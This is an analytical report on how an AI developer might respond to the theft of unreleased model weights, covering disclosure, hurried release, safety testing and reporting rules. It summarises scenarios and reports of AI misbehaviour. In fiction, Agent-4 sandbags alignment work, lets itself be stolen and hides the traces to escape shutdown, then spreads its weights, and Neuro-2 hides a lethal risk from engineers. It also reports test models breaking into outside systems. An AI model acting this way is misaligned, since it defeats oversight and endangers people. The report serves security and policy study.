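# What an AI developer can do after its unreleased model is stolen: disclosure, release, speed and safety testing

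## An unreleased model in someone else's hands

An unreleased AI model is stolen when someone copies, without permission, a model that a company has trained but not yet offered to customers. Governments, especially the American one, worry that a rival state could gain abilities this way that it could not yet build itself. AI safety researchers also worry that a stolen model would run without its developer's protections, and that the developer might start to rush. Most writing on the subject is about preventing theft, and much less is about what a developer should do after a theft with its own plans, which all assumed that nobody else had the model.

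### Model weights, and why a copy is final

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers. During training, the developer passes huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the numbers a little each time to improve its answers. The finished numbers are the model weights, which the research organisation RAND defines as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. To answer a question, a computer loads the weights, turns the question into numbers, does a great deal of arithmetic and turns the result back into words. This does not require the developer's staff, its training data or a repeat of the months of computing used for training.

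A stolen copy of a model is as good as the original. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI (the most capable models of their time), says that a model's weights are effectively a single computer file and that obtaining them is functionally equivalent to having trained the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which a thief avoids paying.

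The equivalence has limits. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, says that weights give cheap use of the full model in "some (though not all) cases". A thief still needs software to run the model and enough specialised chips, and serving millions of people takes far more chips than serving one research team. The thief also misses any improvements made after the model was copied. A shortage of chips may matter less than this suggests, because the thief can train a smaller, cheaper model on the stolen model's answers, a technique called distillation. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that Chinese developers could distill stolen American models to get around US limits on chip exports.

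A developer can cancel a stolen password because its own server checks the password at every login, but it can't cancel stolen weights. They run on the thief's machines, and the developer has no connection through which to switch them off, repair a fault or watch what the thief does with them. Taking down public copies helps a little. Bengio and colleagues explain that sites that host code and models can remove a file, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can upload it somewhere else. Anlatan, the company behind the AI writing and image service NovelAI, complained in a takedown notice to the code-sharing site GitHub that it had caught the same user for the second time distributing "our model and development code". Takedowns don't help if the thief is an intelligence service that keeps the file to itself.

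The copy also loses the developer's safeguards, either at once or soon after. Some safeguards are software around the model, such as filters on questions and answers or monitoring of suspicious accounts, and these stay on the developer's servers. Others are behaviours trained into the weights, such as refusing to help with a weapon, and further training can remove them. Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to pose risks similar to those of weights that a company publishes on purpose, but "potentially without any of the mitigations". This is probably partly because a company planning to publish can prepare, for example by keeping hazardous material out of the training data. The same assessment rates that step as ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards. A company that expects its weights to stay private has less reason to do this. Developers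 can also train identifying behaviours into a model to recognise it later, but nobody has yet found a way to make such marks reliably survive modification.

### What is different about an unreleased model

A thief who steals an unreleased model has something that no other outsider has in any form. If the model were already on sale, everyone could use it through the company's servers, and the thief would gain only private, unsupervised use. This exclusive advantage is separate from the developer's lead, which is the number of months a rival needs to match what the developer has now. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and plans to sell access from April, while its nearest rival would need until September to build one as good. The lead is eight months. If the rival steals the weights in January, the developer loses its lead on that model, and until April the rival has a tool that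 the developer's own customers, including people who defend computer networks, cannot try.

The harm a theft could do depends heavily on the size of the lead. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that adversaries could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" and worsen the race between countries. Published estimates of the lead are shorter. The 2025 piece in The Cipher Brief put Chinese AI 7 to 10 months behind American AI, and Bengio and colleagues put the best models with public weights less than a year behind the best closed ones. A theft can't erase more lead than exists, so a loss of years is plausible mainly if leads grow, or if the stolen model speeds up the thief's own research enough for the thief to pull ahead.

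The second possibility is a large part of why unreleased models deserve separate treatment. Developers use these models internally well before customers see them, and some never go on sale. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in summer 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results, each solving or substantially advancing a long-open problem, and credited them to Astra, an internal model it had not yet released. Mathematics isn't AI research, but that July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter noting that some companies may be close to fully automating AI research. The quantity that matters here is the research speed-up, meaning how many times faster AI research goes with a model's help than without it. A thief gains whatever speed-up the model offers. The developer may want to lock the model away during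 an investigation, but its own researchers may be using it every day.

The other difference is that the safety tests (checks on what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold) may be unfinished. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole course of action, and only then restored limited access. Someone who had copied the model before the pause would have had a version without these fixes, and OpenAI could not have warned anyone about failures it had not yet found. Testing has also become harder, because models more often tell a test apart from real use, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed, Bengio and colleagues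 report.

### Four events that people confuse

News reports use "stolen", "leaked", "breached" and "escaped" loosely, and the right response depends on which of them happened.

In a theft of weights, an outsider copies the file. Everything above applies, and the thief will usually keep quiet about it.

A leak happens when someone with permitted access passes on the weights or the company publishes something by mistake. Meta intended LLaMA only for approved researchers, but someone with access leaked it in 2023. The image generator Stable Diffusion reportedly appeared on the message board 4chan in August 2022, before its release date, and users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*. A company can't recall a leaked file any more than a stolen one. A leak to the whole internet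 gives nobody an exclusive advantage, but an insider who sells the file to one buyer does the same damage as a thief. Leaks can also involve material other than weights. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, through a packaging error, but the model itself did not leak.

Unauthorised use means getting answers without permission from a model that still runs on servers controlled by the company or its partners. Anthropic had given only selected partners, such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco, access to Claude Mythos Preview because it judged that the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group got in on the day of the announcement through the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and reportedly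 used the model for harmless tasks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems, according to Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*. A company can end this kind of use by closing accounts.

Large-scale distillation through customer accounts belongs here too, although headlines often call it theft. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a September 2026 warning from three US agencies that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in this way. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) covers a similar accusation by Anthropic. Distillation gives the imitator a model that resembles the original, but not the original's weights. An unreleased model is mostly safe from it because there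 is no public service to query.

In a break-out, a model gets past the barriers around it with no human intruder. OpenAI models under test did this in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found similar cases among its own models. Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May, and Meta made a comparable disclosure (Willison, 2026). These companies disclosed intrusions into other people's systems, but none reported losing weights. OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype involved (OpenAI, 2026), a remedy that works only if the developer holds every copy. If a model copied its own weights to an outside machine, the break-out would be much closer to a theft.

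### The public record up to December 2026

Bengio and colleagues found "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025. They listed other break-ins at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems. The Cipher Brief also describes a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging, which exposed details of how the company designs its systems, and the 2024 prosecution of a former Google employee for stealing AI trade secrets. The NovelAI case is a possible exception to the finding. Anlatan asserted that its model was circulating without permission, but the takedown notice does not establish how the model got out, and NovelAI was never near the frontier.

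On October 6, 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs and customises models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Its first bulletin reported no sign that anybody had reached customers' models. On November 9 the company corrected this, saying the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Two Chinese-language reports, 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026) and 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026), refer more explicitly to unfinished model weights. Both relied on the company's bulletin, so they count as one source.

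The Fireworks breach is the closest thing to a confirmed theft of weights in the public record, but it is still some way from the case this report covers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes the intruders as a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. Fireworks linked the attack to a trade in which criminals hijack companies' paid access to AI models and resell it, so the weights were probably not the target. Fireworks hasn't made public whose models were taken. Notion, one of the affected customers, used the service to run models whose weights are public, and my best guess is that the stolen models were part-trained variants of public models rather than anything secret. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, lists the losses that Uber, Cursor and Notion each traced to Fireworks: driver's licence data, records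 of coding agents' work and chat transcripts. Fireworks revoked and replaced the stolen credentials but had no equivalent step for the model files. Its account also took a month to change from "no sign" to "incomplete models", which is a reason to put little trust in any company's early all-clear.

No theft of a frontier developer's weights appears to have come to light by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. A state that has a rival's best model gains by staying silent, and the victim has commercial reasons to stay silent too. Bengio and colleagues add that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and that some missing protections, such as secure hardware supply chains, would take years to put in place.

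No developer is publicly known to have responded to the theft of an unreleased frontier model, and perhaps none ever has. The evidence on how one would or should respond comes from scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast in which China steals a leading American model, and from leaks, rules that companies and legislators wrote in advance, and releases that companies hurried for other reasons. The leaks and hurried releases are real events, but none involved a thief with a secret copy, and the responses to such a thief in the scenarios are invented.

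### The choices

A developer that discovers the theft can tell the government, rival companies or the public. It can speed up work on its next model. It can sell access to the stolen model earlier than planned while keeping the weights on its own servers, or give access only to chosen users, such as network defenders. It can publish the weights, so that the thief has nothing others can't get. It can also finish the tests required by its safety framework (a developer's published rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs before use or release). Most of these options can be combined. For example, a company could inform the government on the first day, give defenders access in the second week and keep testing for three months before general release. Publishing the weights is the exception, because if later tests find a problem, the developer can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

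## How published scenarios tell the story

The most detailed account of a developer losing an unreleased model is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month through 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and the writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which people play the parts of companies and governments) and on comments from more than 100 people. The scenario is a forecast, and the writers say they do not endorse many of the choices in it. It is therefore evidence of what well-informed people expect a company to do after a theft, and much weaker evidence of what a company should do. The order of events matters more than the dates, because the writers thought 2027 the single most likely year for AI of roughly human ability but their median estimates were later.

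### OpenBrain before and after the theft

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is still training Agent-2 in January 2027, and the model already triples the speed of the company's research on better training methods. The safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain decides not to release it. *AI 2027* puts the word "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing this decision, because the company mainly wants the model for its own research. A footnote gives two other reasons. Further training is still improving the model a lot, and developers often take a few months between an internal result and a release, partly to look for ways the model misbehaves. About 250 people know what Agent-2 can do, 200 at OpenBrain and 50 in government. Of the 200, 140 work on making models more capable and 10 on alignment, which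 means trying to give a model the goals its developer intended. Several people in the project are spying for China.

By using Agent-2 every day without releasing it, OpenBrain gives a thief the largest possible exclusive advantage. In the story, Chinese leaders start weighing in mid-2026 whether to steal Agent-1 at once or wait for a better model. They expect OpenBrain to notice a theft and tighten security, so they may get only one chance. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2.

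Agent-1, which by then monitors OpenBrain's network traffic, flags an unusual transfer early one morning, and company leaders tell the White House. Nobody seems to debate this, probably because OpenBrain had just presented Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, reasoning that only the executive branch could stop the company. As far as the text shows, OpenBrain tells neither the public nor its American competitors. America's allies know little about the new models either. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it had defined deployment as release to outsiders, so in May the British still haven't seen Agent-2 or its successor. A commitment to test models only before release doesn't cover a stolen model that the company never releases.

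The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, with orders to prevent another theft. OpenBrain shuts down most of its data centres' outside connections. It keeps the fast links between the centres that are training models, because slowing them would delay research too much, but adds monitoring and another layer of encryption. The President also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. By then China has 40% of its AI computing power in one development zone, with no connection to outside networks, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Within about a month DeepCent is running its computers almost as efficiently as the Americans, with Agent-2 doing much of the engineering.

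In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's research plan does not change after Agent-2 is stolen. Three huge data centres run copies of Agent-2 day and night to produce training data, two more update the model, and by March the company has Agent-3. This is very fast, but the theft is not the cause. OpenBrain had bet on using AI to speed up AI research two models earlier, and it would probably have built Agent-3 at the same speed if Agent-2 had not been stolen. *AI 2027* claims only that the theft "heightens the sense of an ongoing arms race", so citing it as a story of a company panicked into rushing by a theft is a misreading.

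In AI 2027, Agent-3 quadruples the pace of research on training methods. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better methods and half to more computing power, so it estimates that overall progress roughly doubles. Agent-3's design also removes a safety check. Earlier models reasoned in written text, which researchers could read to get a good idea of what the model was doing. Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers from step to step, a method the scenario calls "neuralese", so researchers have to ask the model for a summary or try to interpret the numbers with limited tools.

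In April the safety team tests whether Agent-3 has developed goals of its own. It spends less effort on the usual defences against human misuse because OpenBrain plans to keep Agent-3 in-house. OpenBrain is therefore assuming that nobody will steal Agent-3, only two months after Agent-2 was stolen. This has no bad consequences in the story, but the reasoning is bad, because a company that has just lost one model has more reason than before to train safeguards into the next.

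### The one hurried release

OpenBrain rushes out a release in July, five months after the theft, in response to rivals' products. Trailing American companies put out models approaching what OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved human-level AI and releasing Agent-3-mini, a smaller version of Agent-3 that costs a tenth as much to run. It had also released Agent-1 in early 2026 after competitors matched its previous public model. DeepCent's private use of Agent-2 takes no customers from OpenBrain, so it puts no commercial pressure on the company to release anything.

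Outside testers get Agent-3-mini a week before its release. One of them trains it further on public data about biological weapons, and it becomes alarmingly good at giving amateurs detailed instructions. The government believes that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. OpenBrain releases the model anyway, because the model strongly resists attempts to trick it into dropping its refusals and because nobody can retrain it as the tester did while the weights stay on the company's servers.

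A week was enough to find the problem, but probably not enough to change the model and test it again. The case for release then depends entirely on the company keeping the weights secret, and a set of its weights was stolen in February.

### "Just two months behind"

By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, down from about six months in mid-2026. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's writers, estimates each side's research speed-up and how much American sabotage slows the Chinese project.

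| Date | OpenBrain's speed-up | DeepCent's speed-up | Slowdown of DeepCent from sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 2% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 3% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 10% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 40% |

In April, two months after the theft, DeepCent has nearly caught up. It then falls behind again, mainly for lack of chips. It has about 10% of the world's AI computing power, compared with OpenBrain's 20%. OpenBrain's and the White House's specific responses to the theft have little to do with this. Sabotage seriously slows DeepCent only at the end of the year, long after it has benefited from the stolen model.

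In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and speeds up the company's AI research about 50 times. Monitors find that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so this suggests that Agent-4 had been quietly doing those tasks badly. Tools that read the model's internal activity also detect a lot of thinking about deception and AI takeover. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3 until it can finish further tests. Company leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is "just two months behind", so a pause could give China the lead. In October the less worried researchers and executives repeat the two-month figure to a committee of company and government representatives. The chief executive proposes extra safety training and better monitoring,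 which would let work continue at almost full speed.

In *AI 2027*, the theft of Agent-2 harms safety testing seven months later, when it weakens the argument for testing a model two generations on. A pause that would have looked low-risk with a six-month lead looks reckless with a two-month lead. The theft doesn't cut short any test of Agent-2 itself. This kind of harm is awkward for a real company because nobody ever has to decide that the theft justifies skipping a test.

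The argument is also weaker than it sounds. DeepCent, working at a speed-up of 10, would need well over two months to cover what OpenBrain covered in two months at 25 or more, so OpenBrain could stop for longer than "two months behind" suggests. DeepCent's speed would rise as it caught up, which would offset some of the difference. The writers don't treat the argument as decisive either. They wrote two endings from this point, and they prefer the choice to slow down over the choice to race. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down even though DeepCent is just as close.

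This reasoning has reached politics. JD Vance, the US vice president, indicated on Ross Douthat's podcast that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. Some critics conclude that the story works more as a warning about losing to China than about unsafe AI. That seems too harsh, since Vance treated a pause as an open question, but the "two months" argument is easier to remember than the writers' reasons for rejecting it.

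### Several leading companies, and a theft that nobody notices

*AI 2027* places every other company three to nine months behind OpenBrain. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, objects that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta would probably remain significant competitors. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, took up the point in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain is only one month ahead of two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and DeepCent is more than six months behind all three.

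China conspicuously steals Agent-2 in this version too. The White House puts military and intelligence staff into the security teams of all three American companies. The companies accept this and don't slow down, because any that did would lose to the other two. A company in this position has little room to respond to a theft, because its domestic competitors are closer rivals than the thief.

Elaris at first puts a safety check ahead of speed. It experiments with neuralese, finds that opaque reasoning makes misbehaviour harder to catch, and keeps its model thinking in readable text. This slows Elaris for a few months, and by summer it is falling behind OpenBrain. It adopts neuralese after all once new tools from NeuroMorph let it train such a model without the earlier misbehaviour. Elaris ends up with the most trustworthy model of the three, and the government eventually gives it most of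 OpenBrain's computing power. A company deciding whether to keep a safety check could not count on such a favourable outcome.

Commercial pressure again leads to a hurried release. In May and June, company boards argue over whether their engineers need more time to fix faults, and the members who want early revenue and investment win. NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 goes on sale, and a hospital network uses it to update the software that dispenses medication. Neuro-2 removes a rarely used safety check to make the program faster, and four intensive-care patients die. The logs show that it had recognised the danger of overdoses and not told the engineers. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%.

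In October China steals Agent-4, which by then does much of OpenBrain's security work. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets the theft succeed and covers the tracks to get a copy running elsewhere. OpenBrain never finds out, so it neither discloses the theft nor speeds up in response. Later that month the US government has Agent-4 and Elaris's model test each other, concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and orders OpenBrain to stop every copy, but the copies in China keep running. In November American intelligence notices that DeepCent has a vastly better model than it had two months earlier, but still doesn't know why.

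The most speculative part of this scenario is that the AI helps with its own theft. But a theft could go undetected without the AI's help, since a thief able to take a frontier model may well be able to hide the theft. The scenario also shows the limits of a developer's safety tests when a theft stays hidden. The government tests Agent-4 more thoroughly than anyone tests a model in *AI 2027*, gets a roughly correct answer and acts on it, but a copy is still running in another country.

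Agent-4 later spreads its own weights across public websites, and by the time the authorities have taken them down, any government with enough computers can run it. The US response to the escaped weights is the most developed in any of these works. The US threatens sanctions against any country that runs Agent-4, and offers to share 15% of American AI computing power among countries that let inspectors into their data centres. These countries also get a limited release of a version of Elaris's model far stronger than the public one, meant to make the dangerous model less attractive by supplying a safer one. Many countries accept, and over a dozen refuse because they would still depend on the US. Kokotajlo comments that the pace seems a bit too fast and too optimistic to him, though similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

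The scenario's main writer also explains why he gave so little weight to the effect of racing on safety work. In the original story, OpenBrain devotes only 3% of its computing power to alignment, so racing could not reduce that share by much. A theft would likewise do little to reduce a safety effort that is already that small, and the larger question is why the company devoted only 3% to begin with.

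### Aschenbrenner's margin for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, had argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a theft would make safety work impossible. He worries most that China will steal the weights of a model that can do AI research by itself, just before such models start improving one another very quickly. Even if China were far behind, it could then automate its own research at once, and any American lead would vanish. He expects that China would skip safety precautions and that the United States would have to race as well to avoid Chinese dominance.

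He argues that a lead of one to two years gives the developer a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one to two months leaves "no room at all", even if the US stays narrowly ahead to the end.

*AI 2027* reaches the same two months by a different route, and the disagreement is mostly about chips. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, a shortage of computing power holds DeepCent back after the theft. Aschenbrenner thinks China may be able to build far larger data centres than the US, in which case a stolen model that brings it level might be enough for it to win. If he is right about construction, a theft is a much bigger loss than in *AI 2027*, and racing ahead is also less likely to work, because China would be faster. His comfortable case looks out of reach for now, though. Published estimates put the American lead at less than a year, so a theft today would turn a fairly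 small margin into a very small one.

He assumes that a theft forces a race, which is the weakest step in his argument. He doesn't ask whether a developer with a two-month lead could spend one of those months on tests, or whether the thief would stop to consider evidence that the stolen model was unsafe. He does describe a real dilemma for a developer that is close to very powerful AI but years away from adequate security. It can continue and effectively build the technology for China too, or wait until its security is ready and risk losing the lead. A theft is strong evidence that the developer is in this position.

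All three works agree that the American side would keep going. Their agreement should count for something, since Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner know how people at such companies think. It shouldn't count for very much, because the works aren't independent. One organisation produced two of them, and the two men came out of the same company with similar expectations about how fast AI would advance.

### Would OpenBrain really know the same morning?

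In the main story OpenBrain catches the theft almost as it happens, and the signs of a state operation are "unmistakable". The supplement is more cautious. Dean forecasts that the US government would find out within a month. Behind this is a January 2025 poll in which ten participants at a security workshop put the chance of the government learning of such a theft in under a month at 46.9%. Dean raised the estimate because he assumed that the government would be watching AI companies more closely by 2027. So the people he asked thought detection within a month slightly less likely than not, and the story has it within hours. (The poll was about the government, and a company might know earlier and keep quiet.)

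The difference matters a lot for the developer because DeepCent needs about a month to get Agent-2 running well. If OpenBrain learned of the theft after four weeks, DeepCent would already be using the model at close to full efficiency, and any attempt to limit its head start would come too late. Fireworks AI took about a month to correct its first all-clear.

Some companies may have been looking for signs of theft in the wrong place. Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI told The Washington Times (2024) that an insider had described to him a security official at an AI lab who was not worried about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. The account is third-hand and more than two years old, but the mistake is a natural one. Watching for similar models would fail completely against a thief who keeps the stolen model for research, as DeepCent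 mostly does with Agent-2.

### Would there be only one theft?

In *AI 2027*, China steals no further weights. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that a similar theft would now take more than three months, because Agent-3 is a very large file and OpenBrain has closed most of its outside connections. American intelligence is also confident that it would notice preparations for anything more forceful. Timing supports their explanation too, since a model that takes three months to steal is nearly out of date on arrival if the rival is only two or three months behind.

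But the defence depends on models staying large, and in Dean's figures the leading model shrinks by half between April and December 2027 as methods improve. A thief could also settle for a smaller copy that captures most of the value. Dean estimates that a top-priority government effort would take about twelve months to protect weights against the most capable states. He based this on the same ten participants, who gave only a 32.8% chance that the government would respond to a Chinese theft by bringing security to that level within six months. In a separate poll in November 2024, 15 of 27 people doubted that six months would be enough even with a budget above $100 billion, and 21 of 27 expected a state to steal an American frontier model before 2030. These are small groups of people who chose to attend security workshops, so the percentages are rough. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published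 by the research organisation FAR.AI, also warned that developers were not on track even to have the option of protection at this level.

In the story, one spy remains at OpenBrain until August, and through this spy China also learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 without stealing another file.

The most popular response to a theft is to build the next model faster, but this restores a lead only if the next model isn't stolen too. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, which is probably the more realistic of the two on this point, OpenBrain races on from Agent-2 to Agent-4, and China steals Agent-4 as well.

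### Choices that nobody in these stories makes

Neither scenario has OpenBrain respond to the theft by selling access to Agent-2 itself, although Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, assumes that a company in this position would release its best model and undercut any service the thief tried to sell. No developer responds to a theft by publishing weights either. Only Agent-4 makes a stolen model public, and it does so for its own purposes.

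The more surprising gap is that nobody in *AI 2027* gives Agent-2 to the people who run power grids, hospitals or banks so that they can find their own weaknesses before attackers do. American officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability. It is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can search for weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. From February, China has this ability too. The nearest thing to a release to defenders comes in August, when the US gives its closest intelligence allies limited access to Agent-3 to build goodwill in case of conflict with China. A limited release of Agent-2 to defenders would have done OpenBrain little harm, since the main rival it was hiding the model from already had it.

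Nobody tries to talk to the thief about safety, although both projects are running the same model and a fault found by one would concern the other. Months later, China shows interest in an arms control treaty, but American diplomats don't pursue it.

Nobody goes back to test Agent-2, either. In January, OpenBrain's safety team knows from its tests that the model might be able to spread copies of itself across the internet, but not whether it would. The question becomes more urgent in February, because another organisation is now running the model, perhaps with fewer precautions. With a few weeks of tests on Agent-2 without its safeguards, the team could tell the government and network defenders roughly what to prepare for, but its next task in the story is Agent-3.

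## Whom to tell, and how soon

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain apparently tells only the White House about the theft. A real developer could also tell regulators, rival developers, the people who defend likely targets, investors and the public. The law settles little of this. As of December 2026, only two of the main rules seem to cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone: a European code that developers sign voluntarily and an American rule for publicly traded companies.

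The usual reason for keeping quiet after a break-in is that the intruder may still be inside. Investigators want to find every way in before they act, because an intruder who notices a partial clean-up can hide or act faster. This justifies days of silence, perhaps a few weeks. After that, silence is less useful than in most spying cases, because nobody can take the weights back. An intelligence agency may still not want the thief to know that anyone is watching, but the company should stay quiet for that reason only if the agency asks. Silence also leaves the thief's possible targets less time to prepare.

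### Government security agencies

Security agencies can do things the company can't. The FBI can investigate suspects. The National Security Agency (NSA) may be able to see whether a foreign laboratory starts running the model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the defence of critical infrastructure, can warn power companies and hospitals without naming its source. On the first day, the agencies need to know little more than what the company thinks the thief took and when.

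Telling government officials quietly is unlikely to alert the thief, at least until the officials act. The larger drawback is that the company may lose control. Officials who see the model as a national security matter may put their own staff into the company, ask it not to tell anyone else, or press it to keep working at full speed. The think tank CNAS (2025) argued that voluntary information-sharing between AI companies and the federal government already faces hurdles and will probably fall short as companies have more to lose from transparency. They have about the most to lose just after a theft, when they have to admit their own failure.

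Even so, the company should probably call the FBI on the first day it reasonably suspects a theft, without waiting to confirm it. Confirmation can take weeks, as it did at Fireworks AI, while a false alarm means a few days of work for the FBI.

No general federal rule requires a developer to report the theft. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, explains that for now only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. A pending rule would give critical infrastructure organisations 72 hours to report after they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to finish the rule, and in November 2026 the text was still under review at the White House. CISA's 2024 proposal would probably apply to a large AI developer, since it covered most sizeable companies in critical sectors, including information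 technology, but many commenters asked for a narrower scope. Companies that report voluntarily can already have what they submit protected from disclosure, so they have one less reason not to report.

Federal contractors may soon face a separate 72-hour deadline under upcoming rules described in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026). These rules concern sensitive government information, so they would mostly not cover the weights of a commercial model.

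Officials may already have their own test results for a model stolen a week before its launch. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government, and certain operators of critical infrastructure, 30 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Officials would probably have nothing on a model its developer never intended to release, such as the OpenAI prototype in the Hugging Face break-in.

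### Regulators

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the one deadline written with stolen weights in mind. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume developers who follow it are complying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The safety chapter, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". The glossary defines this as access to weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, even if nobody has been harmed.

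The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before it goes on the market, so it should cover a theft between training and launch. Coverage is less certain for a model that the company never means to sell, because the Act regulates models on the EU market.

A company that signed the Code could make two arguments against reporting a theft, but neither looks strong, because the Code expressly names exfiltration and signatories are supposed to read it in the light of its purpose. The first is that the deadline applies when the "involvement" of the developer's model led to the breach, which describes a model that copies itself out better than one that somebody steals. The second is that the Code's glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by its harm: death, serious injury, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, violations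 of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The second argument is much stronger for Meta, which is bound only by the Act.

The first report has to give the dates, the harm so far, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that companies have to report only what they know, but must record what is missing. The company then has to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has taken corrective measures and repaired the harm "if possible", so the case can close even if the stolen copy has not been recovered.

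Reporting to Brussels could be difficult for an American developer if the US government ordered it to keep the theft secret. The Code lets developers remove material from their reports on a model's risks when their national security laws require it, but for incident reports it mentions only EU law as a ground for removal. A developer under such an order would have to rely on the Code's vague exception for "exceptional circumstances".

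Under the Code, a theft may also mean more safety tests for a signatory. A serious incident involving a model or a similar one gives the developer reason to revisit its published case that the risks of its released models are acceptable. If the theft has seriously weakened that case, the developer has to run a full risk assessment again. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers under the Act since August 2026.

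Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. The law makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights. Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, but the definition, quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), includes the theft of weights only when it "results in death or bodily injury". The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but in the statute's text, on the legal site Counsel Stack, this applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. A theft that threatens lives but has not yet hurt anyone therefore seems to fall outside both reporting duties.

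New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with California's 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that every frontier developer must report to the state's Department of Financial Services. The shorter deadline makes no difference to a theft that injures no one, because New York defines a reportable incident the same way California does.

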